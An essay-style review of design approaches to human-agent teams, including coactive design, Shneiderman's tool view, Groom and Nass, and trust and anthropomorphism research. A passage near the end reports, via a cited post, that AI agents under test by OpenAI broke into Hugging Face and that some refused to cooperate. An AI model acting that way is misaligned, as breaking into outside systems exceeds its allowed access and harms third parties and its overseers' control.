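**Recognising the hose** is a hard dependency. The team could have tried to write recognition software, but judged that it would never be as reliable as the operator. The robot still had to know where the hose was, so the operator dragged a virtual hose onto the real one in a 3D model of the scene, and the robot planned its steps from that. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose moved out of line with the real one. The operator could observe the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back.

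**Positioning the hand.** Neither the operator nor the robot was fully reliable, and each could improve the other's attempt, so the dependency was soft in both directions. The operator could correct the hose's position for the robot, or move the hand by dragging a virtual arm. The virtual arm was green when the real arm could reach the position and red when it couldn't, so the operator could predict the result before giving the command.

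The robot's hand hid the hose from its camera, so the team added a view of the 3D model that the operator could turn to any angle to check the grasp. The operator changed the angle 34 times in an average run.

Fitts's two columns would give a sensible answer in three of these rows. For hand positioning they would force a choice between two unreliable options, where the team kept both. Even in the hose-recognition row, assigning the job to the operator leaves out how the robot finds out the answer. Johnson and colleagues cite the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who observed that treating work purely as a matter of assignment makes the problems of coordination disappear from the analysis. (They also object to choosing a level of automation without asking how it changes these dependencies.)

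Coactive design overlaps with the first view. It begins with a conventional task analysis, and its performer ratings are a list like Fitts's, drawn up for one job. Sheridan's supervisor monitors and intervenes, which already requires observability and directability. Coactive design adds ways for people and agents to help each other, worked out for each capacity, whereas supervisory control mostly has one person watching over the whole.

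### Evidence from the robotics competitions

The IHMC team won with 52 of a possible 60 points, and the runner-up, Worcester Polytechnic Institute, scored 39. Twenty-six teams from eight countries had qualified for the competition, which also included walking over rough ground and driving a car. DARPA had restricted bandwidth to encourage autonomous robots, and the IHMC team decided to accept a penalty for involving its operator more. The penalty turned out to be small. Among the nine teams in the published results, IHMC came fourth for bandwidth saved and third for time.

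The score alone does not show that the method caused the win. No team attempted the tasks with the same robot software and staff but a different design method, and the people reporting the success had invented the method. Part of IHMC's lead may have come from better walking software or a better operator. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have come up with the same interface without coactive design.

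A change the team made during development is more informative, because the robot and the task stayed the same. The team first automated the grasp and lift by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the playback gave the operator no chance to check it. After many failures, the team let the operator go through the recording one step at a time, with a preview of each action. Any failure still meant abandoning the recording and making a new one, so in the final version the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

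The team used 50 of these scripts over its five hose runs in the competition. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight. This is good evidence that automation of this kind works better when a person can see and alter it, although there is no count of earlier failures for comparison. It is weaker evidence for the analysis table, since a team without one might also have added a way to interrupt after enough failures. SUPERMAN, Brooks's robot arm of the 1970s, combined recorded sequences with a stop button long before such tables existed.

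The competition also shows that an optional form of support can be necessary even when it is rarely used. The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands in the hose runs, but by the team's account, three of the five runs would have failed without the older method of moving one joint at a time. A designer looking for savings might have removed that method.

IHMC continued to do well when the contest moved to physical robots. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team came first or second in each of the three phases. At the 2015 finals it finished second to the South Korean team KAIST. The Robot Report described IHMC's approach as a sliding scale of autonomy, in which the operator took over when the robot seemed stuck. The leader of Carnegie Mellon University's third-placed team said that his team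 divided the work in a similar way. If teams using other design processes divided the work in much the same way, that supports sharing the work between person and robot more than it supports IHMC's particular design process.

All of this evidence concerns operators concentrating on a single robot. The method does not directly address the time and effort that coordination takes, the tenth challenge on the 2004 list. An operator who changes the viewing angle 34 times to pick up one hose could not do the same for ten robots at once. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, nevertheless extend the approach to AI in general under the name "teaming intelligence". They present it as a guide to which capabilities developers should build, and how, rather than as another capability to add.

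### Why unlike partners should contribute different things

Atlas has a human shape, but its operator interface did not imitate human interaction. Unlike a human colleague, the robot could be shown to the operator from behind, with an arm that turned red before it overreached. These features were useful because they displayed facts about the robot that the operator could not have guessed.

Klein and colleagues argue that people often predict what a teammate will do by asking what they would do in the same position, and that this usually fails with a machine because it reaches decisions differently. An agent therefore has to make its state and next actions obvious. By the same reasoning, a human-like manner could do harm if it encouraged people to predict the agent's actions by imagining themselves in its place.

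People and machines also have different strengths. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, cites work on wilderness search and rescue in which people were better at concentrating on likely places, while robots covered the ground systematically. Cila also discusses Welge and Hassenzahl's proposal that designers should use a robot's "superpowers", such as endless patience and never taking things personally, instead of copying human skills. Others compare human-robot teams with teams of people and animals, where a search dog, for example, is useful because its sense of smell differs from its handler's.

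The names of these superpowers come from human character traits. A robot is "patient" only in the sense that repetition does not tire it. But the design advice does not depend on the names. Cila applies it to robots used during the Covid-19 pandemic. A robot that sprayed disinfectant kept people out of danger. But a sign could have done the job of one that recited distancing rules in a supermarket, and a thermal camera could have done the job of one that took temperatures at a door.

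Different strengths are a good reason to give people and agents different work, but not much of a reason for agents to communicate differently from people. A program could search a hillside in a way no person would and still report what it found in ordinary conversation. Several of the ten challenges require skills that only people had in 2004. The ideal agent would understand what a teammate's pauses or quickening pace meant, and would negotiate over goals. Klein and colleagues thought that agents might eventually join teams the way a young child or a novice can, taking language literally and missing nuance.

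Language models have made that comparison look dated. The collaborator-level agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme already does a fair amount of what the 2004 paper meant by negotiation. The paper's warning that more adaptable agents may be less predictable has held up better, since an agent that can answer almost any request in its own way is also hard to predict.

### Does joint activity bring human attributes back in?

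Cila provides a way to test this. She turns three criteria from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what makes an activity truly shared into eleven questions for designers. Her running example is two flatmates cleaning a living room. Each is committed to cleaning it together, responds to what the other is doing, and is ready to help. If they instead agree that one will vacuum before work and the other will mop in the evening, and have no further contact, Bratman calls it "prepackaged cooperation", which falls short of full cooperation. Cila says that agents need not copy every attribute of human collaboration, but the criteria describe people, which raises the question of what an agent would need to meet them.

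*Responsiveness* is the easiest for a machine. Cila imagines a jacket for a veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder that monitors heart rate and muscle tension and guides the wearer through breathing exercises when stress rises. The jacket has to distinguish stress from the exertion of running for a bus, and the wearer has to be able to understand and override it, but it doesn't need a face or a personality. Human-like explanations can even be a disadvantage. In an experiment by Stange and Kopp that Cila describes, a robot that explained its behaviour by a human-like need, such as wanting company, got lower ratings than one that referred to its intentions and actions.

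*Support* requires an agent to notice when help would be useful and to ask for help itself, as Fong's robot did with a photograph and a question. How the agent does this matters, because people dislike taking orders from a machine. Cila cites two remedies. Torrey and colleagues had robots soften their advice with phrases like "I think" and "probably", and people found them more considerate and less controlling. Nikolaidis and colleagues had a robot explain that it needed to see the door with its forward-facing camera, and people adapted to it more. Softening advice borrows a human social habit, whereas the camera explanation gives people a fact about the machine. Of the two, only the explanation was reported to change how people worked with the robot.

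*Commitment* brings the human attributes back. For Bratman, each participant intends that they do the task together, and Cila adds that the parties are responsible to each other for their intentions as well as for their share of the work. Klein and colleagues likewise want an agent to "understand" and accept the team's goals, though their quotation marks suggest some unease about the word. A program can keep to an assigned goal, avoid conflicting plans and report that it is about to fail, but it cannot owe anyone anything. Cila deals with this partly through meaningful human control, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its behaviour. That person then holds the moral part of the commitment, and the agent holds the part that engineers can build and test.

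That is enough for a team to function, but only if its members know that the agent's commitment goes no further. Cila also writes that collaboration obliges people to reciprocate, and treats bullying robots as a breach of good conduct between collaborators. Someone who kicks a delivery robot lets down the people waiting for the delivery. But the robot could only be wronged as a partner if it had a kind of standing that the ten challenges were written not to require.

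## Third view: build powerful tools and keep "teammate" for people

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks designers should stop picturing computers as teammates. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) also rejects "collaborator" and "co-active partner", and cites Johnson and colleagues' coactive design as an example of the mistake. He doesn't mind if users talk about their computers this way, but he worries that designers who picture a teammate will copy people and overlook what only computers can do.

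The disagreement goes back at least to 1997, when Shneiderman publicly debated Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes wanted software agents that would take initiative based on a user's interests. Shneiderman wanted software that its users could understand and control. He recalls the debates in a 2021 essay, *Human-Centered AI*.

### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Shneiderman blames Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the belief that a machine can do more only if people control less. He replaces the single scale with two, one for human control and one for automation, so a design can be high or low on each. The table shows one of his examples for each combination, along with his four designs for a device that gives hospital patients pain relief.

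| Human control | Automation | Example | Pain-relief device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Mousetrap | A drip regularly delivers a fixed amount of morphine |
| Low | High | Airbag | The machine sets the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, which can't measure how much it hurts |
| High | Low | Playing the piano | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, with a wait of 6–10 minutes between doses and a limit on the total |
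| High | High | Phone camera | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a safe dose for that patient and illness |

Some products belong in other rows of the table. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano for pleasure don't want the playing automated. But for complex tasks that designers don't fully understand, Shneiderman recommends aiming high on both scales. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, but the user still sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to move the focus from a nearby bush to the person behind it.

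A system can have too much automation or too much human control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the flight-control software MCAS relied on a single sensor, the manual didn't mention it, and pilots weren't trained to override it. Too much human control can also kill people, so a jet's reverse thrust works only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

The pain-relief device is a less convincing example than the camera. In the third design, the patient controls the amount of morphine within fixed limits. In the fourth, the patient asks for relief and the software chooses the dose, so the patient loses some control over the dose, which is the trade-off the framework was supposed to avoid. Control and automation are both high only because they apply to different decisions, with the patient deciding when the pain needs treating and the software deciding how much morphine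 is safe.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens could already describe such a mixture by giving each stage its own level of automation. Shneiderman thinks their scheme still implies that full automation is the goal. That criticism is unfair, because they wanted software only to suggest an option when a decision was risky. Shneiderman also says that objective measures of control and autonomy still need to be developed, so for now a designer has to judge where a product falls on either scale.

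### Supertools, tele-bots, control centres and active appliances

Designers who give up the teammate metaphor need something else to aim for. Shneiderman offers four alternatives, and the lecture slides *Human Centered AI* sort familiar products under them:

- **Supertools** extend what their users can do. The Bloomberg Terminal shows financial data in linked windows that stay where the user puts them, and more than 300,000 people were paying $20,000 a year for one when Shneiderman described it.
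- **Tele-bots** are devices that a person operates from a distance, even if they do a good deal automatically. A surgeon at a console guides the instruments of the da Vinci surgical robot. A drone can hover or fly home by itself and still have a pilot.
- **Control centres** let people oversee many devices at once. Shneiderman's fourth pain-relief design includes one, where hospital staff would monitor hundreds of the devices, deal with failures and review the records.
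- **Active appliances** do a job by themselves once someone has chosen the settings. Examples are dishwashers, thermostats, pacemakers and the Roomba.

Tele-bots are close to supervisory control, and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* notes that they bring Sheridan's work to mind.

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman gives an example of how the teammate metaphor can lead to a worse design. One team designed a rescue robot that described its video images to the operator in text messages, but the operator would have learned more, and faster, from the video. He also names a fallacy after Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher whose experiments showed that people respond socially to computers with human-like features. The fallacy is to conclude that designers should make computers human-like. The experiments didn't test whether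 people would have worked better with a different design.

Shneiderman's own evidence has a similar gap. He mostly points to successful products, without comparing tool-like and teammate-like versions of the same product. Some of his examples are also dated. The 2021 essay reported that online courses in which students track their own progress on screen had replaced tutoring systems with chatty avatars, but many students now study with chatbots.

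### Groom and Nass on why robots fail as teammates

Nass also came to doubt the teammate metaphor. Nass and colleagues (1996) set out to show that a shared identity and interdependence would be enough for people to treat a computer as a teammate. But in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Nass argued that robots "fail as teammates". The two positions are compatible, since people may accept a machine as a teammate in a short experiment and reject it when real work goes wrong.

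The 2007 argument, with details from a restatement by Groom, in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* (2008), runs roughly as follows:

1. Successful human teammates share a goal and a mental model, meaning a common picture of the work. They put the group's needs before their own, welcome depending on each other, know and fulfil their roles, and trust one another.
2. A team may refuse to accept a member who doesn't meet these requirements, or reject that member when problems arise.
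3. Robots have no human-like mental models and no sense of self, so they can't meet the requirements.
4. Calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect that it will meet them. When it doesn't, "a negative response is unavoidable".
5. Designers should therefore look for other ways to organise groups of people and robots, with robots in roles that complement what people do.

Groom treats conversation as the requirement that all the others depend on. Each partner has to work out what a message means, infer what the other took it to mean, and check that the two interpretations match. Without this, people can't be sure that the robot shares their goal.

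In a search-and-rescue team, the human members want to survive, protect each other and finish the job, while a robot has only the few goals that someone has given it. The robot might drive into a fire and destroy itself, and Groom expects its teammates to feel frustrated and betrayed. In a complementary role, the same behavior is useful. A team that sends a robot into a fire because no person should go has already accepted that it may lose the robot.

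Designers can give people and agents complementary roles and still think of them as a team. Nancy Cooke, one of the researchers behind the drone experiments, tells designers "Don't Replicate Ourselves" in the slides for *The Future Workforce*, but she bases her advice on how human teams work.

### Which premises still hold

Language-model agents have overtaken much of what Groom wrote about ability.

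| Requirement | Robots, according to Groom in 2008 | Language-model agents now |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Some recognised words or gestures, but none came close to full conversation | Can discuss a task, ask what a request means and correct a misunderstanding |
| Understanding people's motives | Lacked knowledge of common goals and how they lead to actions | Can often infer why someone wants a thing done |
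| Shared mental model | Had nothing that served the purpose | Can explain the plan and who does what, though their errors may still surprise people |
| Shared goal | Had a few simple goals, set by a person | Can break a complex goal into parts, but people still assign it |
| Putting the group first | Had no hierarchy of personal and team goals | Can rank goals, but have no career or safety to give up |
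| Repairing trust | Needed better conversation to do it | Can admit a mistake and apologise, but lose nothing by it |

Judging agents by what they can do is fair to Groom, who allowed that a robot might not need a mental model if another system served the same purpose.

The last two rows depend on having a stake in the outcome, and making an agent more capable doesn't give it one. A nurse who gives the wrong drug may lose sleep, the trust of colleagues or a licence. A hospital can instruct an agent to treat the same error as serious, but the agent won't lose any of these things if it makes that error.

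However, a team may not need every member to have a stake. The first premise describes successful teams of people, who are reliable partly because they fear letting others down. A machine could be reliable for other reasons, such as thorough testing. If so, Groom and Nass identified something that makes human teams work but did not show that every team needs it.

The fourth premise, about expectations, doesn't depend on what machines can do. Alexandra Harris-Watson, a psychologist at Purdue, has found signs that calling an AI agent a "teammate" can make people less willing to work with it, according to the university's *Teammate or tool?*. But dropping the label doesn't stop people from responding socially. Groom cites a study of the Roomba in family homes in which half the families formed a social relationship with it. Some gave it a name, and some arranged "play dates" for several Roombas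 to clean together. Shneiderman classes the Roomba as an active appliance, but some owners evidently see it differently. Part of Groom's complaint was that designers of tools ignored these social responses because they hadn't intended to cause them.

### Why a person has to own the work

An agent's lack of a stake also matters to people outside the team. If an agent sends a patient the wrong prescription, the patient needs someone who can explain the error, put it right and face a penalty for carelessness. A court can't fine the agent, and an employer can't discipline it. The employer can switch it off, but that is like returning a faulty product. If staff treat the agent as responsible, in practice nobody is, so a named person has to be accountable for whatever the agent produces.

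Shneiderman argues this on legal and moral grounds, saying that computers are never liable or accountable and that he expects this to remain so. Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group gives a managerial reason. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, that some person has to be responsible for the process because AI "can't be hired or fired" and has no performance reviews. Kropp led an experiment in which people caught fewer errors in a document when they thought an "AI employee" had written it.

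A machine's name can make it clearer who is responsible for it. Shneiderman approves of the US Air Force's decision to call its drones "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned", because the newer term includes the person in charge. He also wants robots to keep activity logs, like the flight recorders on aircraft, so that investigators can work out what happened.

Naming a person as an agent's owner is not enough if that person couldn't have prevented the agent's mistake. The pilots of the 737 MAX were nominally in command of an aircraft containing software that nobody had told them about. An owner needs to be able to see what the agent is doing and to stop it, so observability and directability matter here too. The owner also needs enough time to use them. If someone is accountable for the output of 50 agents but can read the work of only five, the work of the other 45 will go unchecked.

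The argument shows that people must remain responsible, but it does not rule out the word "teammate". The National Academies committee uses the word while insisting on human control. The argument does count against any design or job title that makes staff feel less responsible. Hinds, Roberts and Jones, in *Whose Job Is It Anyway*, concluded from an experiment that machine-like robots suit situations in which people should feel personally responsible.

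### Working animals and sidekicks

A search dog can't be liable for anything either, but its handler still relies on it as a partner. In the online discussion *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a researcher reports that people often cite such dogs in reply to the claim that a teammate needs human cognitive abilities. *Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams* (Phillips, Ososky and colleagues, 2012) proposed animals as a guide for military robots that were about to become more autonomous. It described a range of human-animal teams that could inform both the robots' design and people's training.

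The comparison is apt in several ways. Most people have more experience with animals than with robots, and they don't expect a dog to reason like a person. *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* (Lum, 2023) suggests that they may therefore be less frustrated when the dog fails. A handler searching for narcotics guides the dog and learns to read its alerts, which takes frequent practice together. Roles are also less interchangeable than in human teams. *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (Cohen, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a nurse could train to become a surgeon, whereas ethical, legal and technical limits restrict the roles that people can give to animals and machines.

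Lum's comparison also rests on the fact that neither animals nor robots could communicate in natural language, which is no longer true of many agents. Unlike a dog, a language-model agent can discuss the plan, but it has nothing to lose, while a dog can get hurt and wants its reward. The agent's fluency encourages the human expectations that the animal model was supposed to prevent. The animal model is still useful for deciding on roles, training and responsibility, but it offers little help with how an agent should talk.

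Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), in *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, call the debate "quite sterile" for people who have to build things. They propose modeling the software on a fictional sidekick, such as Batman's butler Alfred. A sidekick does some of the work and makes the rest easier, anticipates what the hero needs, and stays out of the way. Their design principles include automating chores that don't need a human brain, fitting the user's existing way of working, and preferring simplicity to clever features. The user stays in control and can turn the automated help off.

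They applied these principles to three prototypes for the US military. ALFRED searches hundreds of thousands of documents for intelligence analysts and adjusts its suggestions to the stage of their work. CHEWBACCA shows junior aircraft mechanics step-by-step instructions in augmented-reality glasses. MAVERICK searches for patterns in missile-defence simulations. None of them behaves much like a character. In normal use, CHEWBACCA displays only the instructions, some tips and a list of tools.

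A sidekick is a tool that can also anticipate, preparing something before the user asks. This makes it harder to predict, a problem Klein and colleagues also saw in adaptable agents, and the off switch only partly makes up for it. Bruni and colleagues report no test of whether the sidekick metaphor leads to better products than other metaphors do, and they have considered only pairs of one person and one sidekick. Two of them work at Aptima, which has trademarked "Sidekick".

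### When "tool" no longer fits

Many agents now serve more than one person. Suppose a company puts an agent in a chat channel that several departments share. The agent detects that a supplier has missed a delivery and starts looking for a replacement. Sales asks it to fill the largest order first, while the warehouse asks it to fill the oldest. It also has a record that the head of finance ruled out one of the possible replacements last month. A tool normally waits until someone uses it and then does what that person wants, but this agent started work without being asked and then received conflicting requests from two departments.

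Shneiderman could reply that ordinary machines already have each of these features. A lift takes requests from many people and moves to where passengers are likely to be. A learning thermostat records a household's habits and turns the heating on without a command. But a lift handles competing requests by a fixed rule, and each passenger only has to give it a floor number. The agent has to interpret what people ask for, decide whose request has priority, and judge whether it may tell sales what it learned from finance. Organisations use roles, reporting lines and confidentiality rules to settle these matters for their staff. The agent needs an equivalent, and thinking of it as a tool gives a designer no reason to provide one.

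The tool metaphor also makes ownership look simpler than it is. Whoever is holding a hammer is usually responsible for it. But if the agent orders from an unsuitable supplier, sales and the warehouse can each truthfully say they never asked for a new supplier. The company has to decide in advance who owns the agent, whose instructions count, and what the agent may remember.

This objection is stronger against the word "tool" than against Shneiderman's designs, because a control centre with a log, a set of priorities and a person in charge could manage the agent quite well. Researchers still disagree about which word to use. In 2025, Naikar, Hoffman and colleagues published a set of essays on the choice, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*, with contributors including Gary Klein, who also co-wrote the ten challenges. Whichever word people use, the agent in the chat channel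 needs a place in the organisation, but it could fill that place without a first name or a personality.

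## Fourth view: give agents human-like social skills

People start learning social signals in early childhood, and by adulthood most can tell from a pause that a colleague is unsure and know roughly what someone commits to by apologizing. Supporters of the fourth view want agents to use the same signals so that their human teammates have less to learn. Their three main arguments are that people treat computers socially whatever designers do, that human-like cues stop people from abandoning an agent after a mistake, and that agents trained on human writing behave enough like people for human psychology to be a good guide to them. Each argument needs its own evidence, and they don't all support the same design.

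### People respond socially to computers anyway

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues repeated experiments on how people treat each other, but replaced one of the people with a computer. *Mobile Health Interventions*, a paper on health apps, describes one about politeness. People rated a computer they had worked with more favorably when they gave the rating on that computer than when they gave it on another computer or on paper, though they denied being polite.

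*Talking body* (2024) summarizes findings that people also preferred computers that flattered them, applied gender stereotypes to computers, and viewed a computer more positively if it was labeled a "teammate". Nass thought that people apply social habits to computers "mindlessly", even though they know computers have no feelings. Researchers call the finding "computers are social actors".

The effect may not last. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) reports that a direct replication did not find it. Nass's participants used computers daily, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that seemed sociable was new to them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) nevertheless predicts that the effect will hold for chatbots, which are newer and give stronger social cues. If novelty was the cause, the effect may also fade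 as people get used to chatbots.

Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021), in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, apply the argument to military teams. They think that seeing purposes in moving things is a basic part of human perception. They argue that suppressing it would be neither possible nor useful, so designers should deliberately bring it out and control it. They distinguish explicit anthropomorphism, which people express in words, from implicit anthropomorphism, which shows in their reactions. The two can differ, since a soldier may truthfully say that a robot is only a machine and still react to it as a comrade.

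Cappuccio and colleagues expect the implicit kind to matter most in "hot" scenarios, which are fast, dangerous and physical, and much less in "cold" ones, such as analysing intelligence at a desk. Someone under fire has little attention to spare for a status display. Drivers can often tell from the way a car moves that it is about to cut in. If a military convoy mixed human drivers with driverless vehicles whose movements lacked such cues, the drivers might find it harder to keep formation. Cappuccio and colleagues also favour controlling robots by gesture, which takes little training and leaves more attention for other work.

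Even if the response is unavoidable, designers don't have to strengthen it. Pilots flying in cloud can't help feeling that a long, steady turn is level flight, so aircraft designers give them an instrument that shows the true horizon. Designers might also want to weaken some of the social responses that Nass found, such as gender stereotypes and a liking for flattery.

People respond socially even to machines without human-like features. Nass got his results with ordinary computers. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave names and genders to bomb-disposal robots that barely looked like people or animals, and mourned them when they were damaged. At least one soldier risked his life to save a robot from enemy fire. The researcher Julie Carpenter advises caution about giving such robots a human shape because it might strengthen the attachment.

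Cappuccio and colleagues reply that evidence of risky behaviour is "scarce, merely anecdotal", and that training and monitoring could address such behaviour. But they also call the evidence on whether driverless vehicles need human-like cues sparse, and on that question they rely on the practical knowledge of car designers. They should apply the same standard of evidence to the benefits as to the risks.

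The convoy example does make a good case for movement that people can read. When a driverless truck slows and drifts towards the kerb before stopping, the driver behind can foresee the stop without the truck needing a face. Johnson and colleagues ask for this predictability in coactive design, and here people can see it at a glance. But a driver relying on a glance could mistake a hesitation caused by a sensor fault for ordinary caution, and would have little time to find out otherwise.

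### Does trust that survives errors help?

The main evidence that human-like cues protect trust comes from three experiments in *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less for the more human-like agents, an effect the researchers call "trust resilience". The difference was larger when uncertainty was greater. When the agents also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared.

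*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021), a US Air Force report, describes a task in which people worked out which number came next in a pattern, with advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. People initially trusted the computer most and followed its advice more often. Once the advice got worse, their trust in the computer fell faster. A common explanation is that people expect machines to be almost perfect, so they react strongly when one makes a mistake.

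Calibrated trust means relying on an agent about as much as its reliability warrants. Here the advice was getting worse, so the participants who trusted the computer more while it was reliable, and less once it wasn't, were arguably better calibrated than those who kept trusting the avatar, unless trust in the computer fell further than the quality of its advice.

An invented example shows when resilience helps. Suppose someone working alone gets 70 answers in 100 right.

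| Agent's reliability after its first mistake | Correct answers if the person keeps following it | Correct answers if the person stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 90% | 90 | 70 |
| Drops to 50% | 50 | 70 |

In the top row, a person who gives up on the agent loses 20 correct answers, and resilience prevents that loss. In the bottom row, resilience causes a loss of the same size. A running record of the agent's accuracy could help the person tell an isolated mistake from a lasting decline, but an avatar can't, because it looks the same in both cases.

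The resilience effect itself is uncertain. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) tried to replicate it with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. Each person guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust in it and then gave a final answer. The agents were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their reliability fell in steps from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. The study was not an exact replication, because the task was new and each participant dealt with all four agents.

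Other experiments compare people with machines, which is a slightly different question. Alarcon's own studies, with 953 participants online and 204 in person, used a game in which the participant lent money to a partner who collected boxes in a virtual maze. The partner's behaviour was pre-recorded. After two good rounds, the partner might run into buildings, keep money it had promised to return, or collect boxes that paid only itself. Robot partners lost more trust than human ones after some kinds of failure, but not all. Poor performance reduced trust the most. These results fit the idea that people forgive other people more easily, but they don't show that a machine can earn the same forgiveness by looking human. *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines* (2016), a small brain-imaging experiment, had the opposite result. By the second run, participants followed bad advice less when it came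 from a human than when it came from a machine.

People's opinions of an agent can also differ from how they respond to it. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Lee and Nass that showed people fictional opinions attributed to other participants. The opinions appeared in a text box, beside a stick figure or from an animated character. People rated the animated character as the most trustworthy and competent but conformed most to the opinions in the text box.

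Apologies are probably the best case for giving agents a human-like social skill. Kox and Kerstholt tested an agent's apologies after it had let its human partner down. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent expressed regret, and recovered more when it also explained itself. Expressing regret therefore helped restore trust in a way that an explanation alone did not.

But an agent's expression of regret is a poor guide to whether the fault will recur, because the agent has nothing at stake and a designer can make it apologise without fixing anything. An explanation is more useful for calibrating trust, because the user can sometimes check it and use it to predict when the mistake will happen again.

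Another study's conclusion is in its title, *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023). *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a 2025 Lund University dissertation that used videos of agents, similarly found that performance may affect trust more than human-like looks or behaviour do.

### Predicting an agent and giving it a persona

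Klein and colleagues warned in 2004 that people who predict a machine by imagining themselves in its place will usually get it wrong. Goedecke (2026) argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that this is the best method available for predicting today's agents. He wrote the post in September, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Commentators were arguing over whether to describe the agents in human terms.

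Goedecke reports that some agents were persuaded to sacrifice themselves for the group, and that agents worked on tasks that helped the collective but not themselves. They formed a hierarchy of planners and executors, and some argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke thinks that someone who sees the agents as broadly human-like would expect all of these behaviours, without needing a new theory for each one as they would if they saw the agents as ordinary programs. The agents resemble humans because developers train them on human text and then deliberately give them a personality.

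He says this requires no claim about what goes on inside an agent. People say Amazon "wants" something, though a company has no feelings. "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a chess program's move better than "Stockfish is multiplying floating-point numbers" does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had intentions because doing so helps explain its behaviour.

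Goedecke's chess example supports attributing a goal to a program, but not the human psychology he also wants to attribute. A player can predict Stockfish by assuming that it is trying to win, but would go wrong by also assuming that it gets tired or loses its nerve. Goedecke's evidence for human psychology is mostly behaviour that he explains after the event. His theory covers both self-sacrifice and refusal to cooperate, so it needs a way to tell beforehand which will happen. Still, training on human text is a reason to expect human-like behaviour, and it did not apply to the machines of 2004. A fair test would ask some people to forecast an agent's next action by human analogy and others to use different methods, then score the forecasts.

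Pavel Samsonov took the opposite side eleven days later in *Assigning agency to AI means surrendering your own* (2026). He objects to calling Anthropic's model Claude a colleague because doing so encourages people to stop thinking about how its output was produced. Someone who questions a document now hears "I don't know, Claude wrote it", perhaps after several people have already relied on the document. His most serious example is a US military analyst who sent out an AI-generated report without checking its false claim that a Chinese ship bound for Iran was carrying nuclear materials. Samsonov also quotes the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who complains that saying a model "went rogue" attributes the decision to the model instead of the people who set up the situation.

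Goedecke's post already points out that if overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would be responsible, even though interns are human. That logic is right, but Samsonov's worry is about how people behave when they hear agents described in human terms. The military case doesn't settle whether such descriptions change behavior, because Samsonov gives no sign that the analyst thought of the software as a colleague, and people also fail to check machines that nobody mistakes for human. Experiments are needed to find out whether names, voices and job titles make people check less.

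A company could accept both arguments. Its security staff could read an agent's logs and ask what an ambitious intern with the same passwords would try next, while the employees who use the agent see a plain interface labelled with the agent's function and the person accountable for it. The opposite combination is worse. A booking program that follows fixed rules but has a first name and a chatty manner invites comparisons with humans that will mislead its users.

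A language model's personality is not fully separate from its behavior, because the training that produces the personality can affect how the model acts as well as how it sounds. A designer can remove an agent's name or avatar without changing its decisions, but may not be able to remove a trained tendency to be agreeable without changing them.

### What an AI teammate has to be able to do

Researchers who study these teams mostly want agents to have skills. *Teamwork in human-machine teaming*, a 2022 editorial, reports that Lyons and colleagues derived three core factors from research on human teams: inferring what others intend, sharing a mental model of the work, and communicating for the benefit of the team. The National Academies committee lists more requirements, and most of them need only coordination, though the committee doesn't sort them by how human-like the agent must be.

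| What the agent has to do | Does this require human-likeness? |
|---|---|
| Fill a distinct role, with enough overlap to cover for others | No |
| Pursue goals that don't conflict with its teammates' goals | No |
| Hold an accurate picture of the task, the equipment and its teammates' abilities and needs | No, but it needs information about people |
| Get accurate information to the right member at the right time | No |
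| Confirm or improve others' understanding, and answer questions in terms of their expertise | Partly; conversation helps |
| Work out what its teammates intend | Perhaps; it depends how deep the understanding must go |
| Train with the team | No |

Teams don't always need ordinary language to work together. The committee points out that ordinary language is ambiguous, that military and aviation crews often use brevity codes instead, and that people and animals cooperate through signals and observed behaviour. It suggests developing a special language for people and AI systems.

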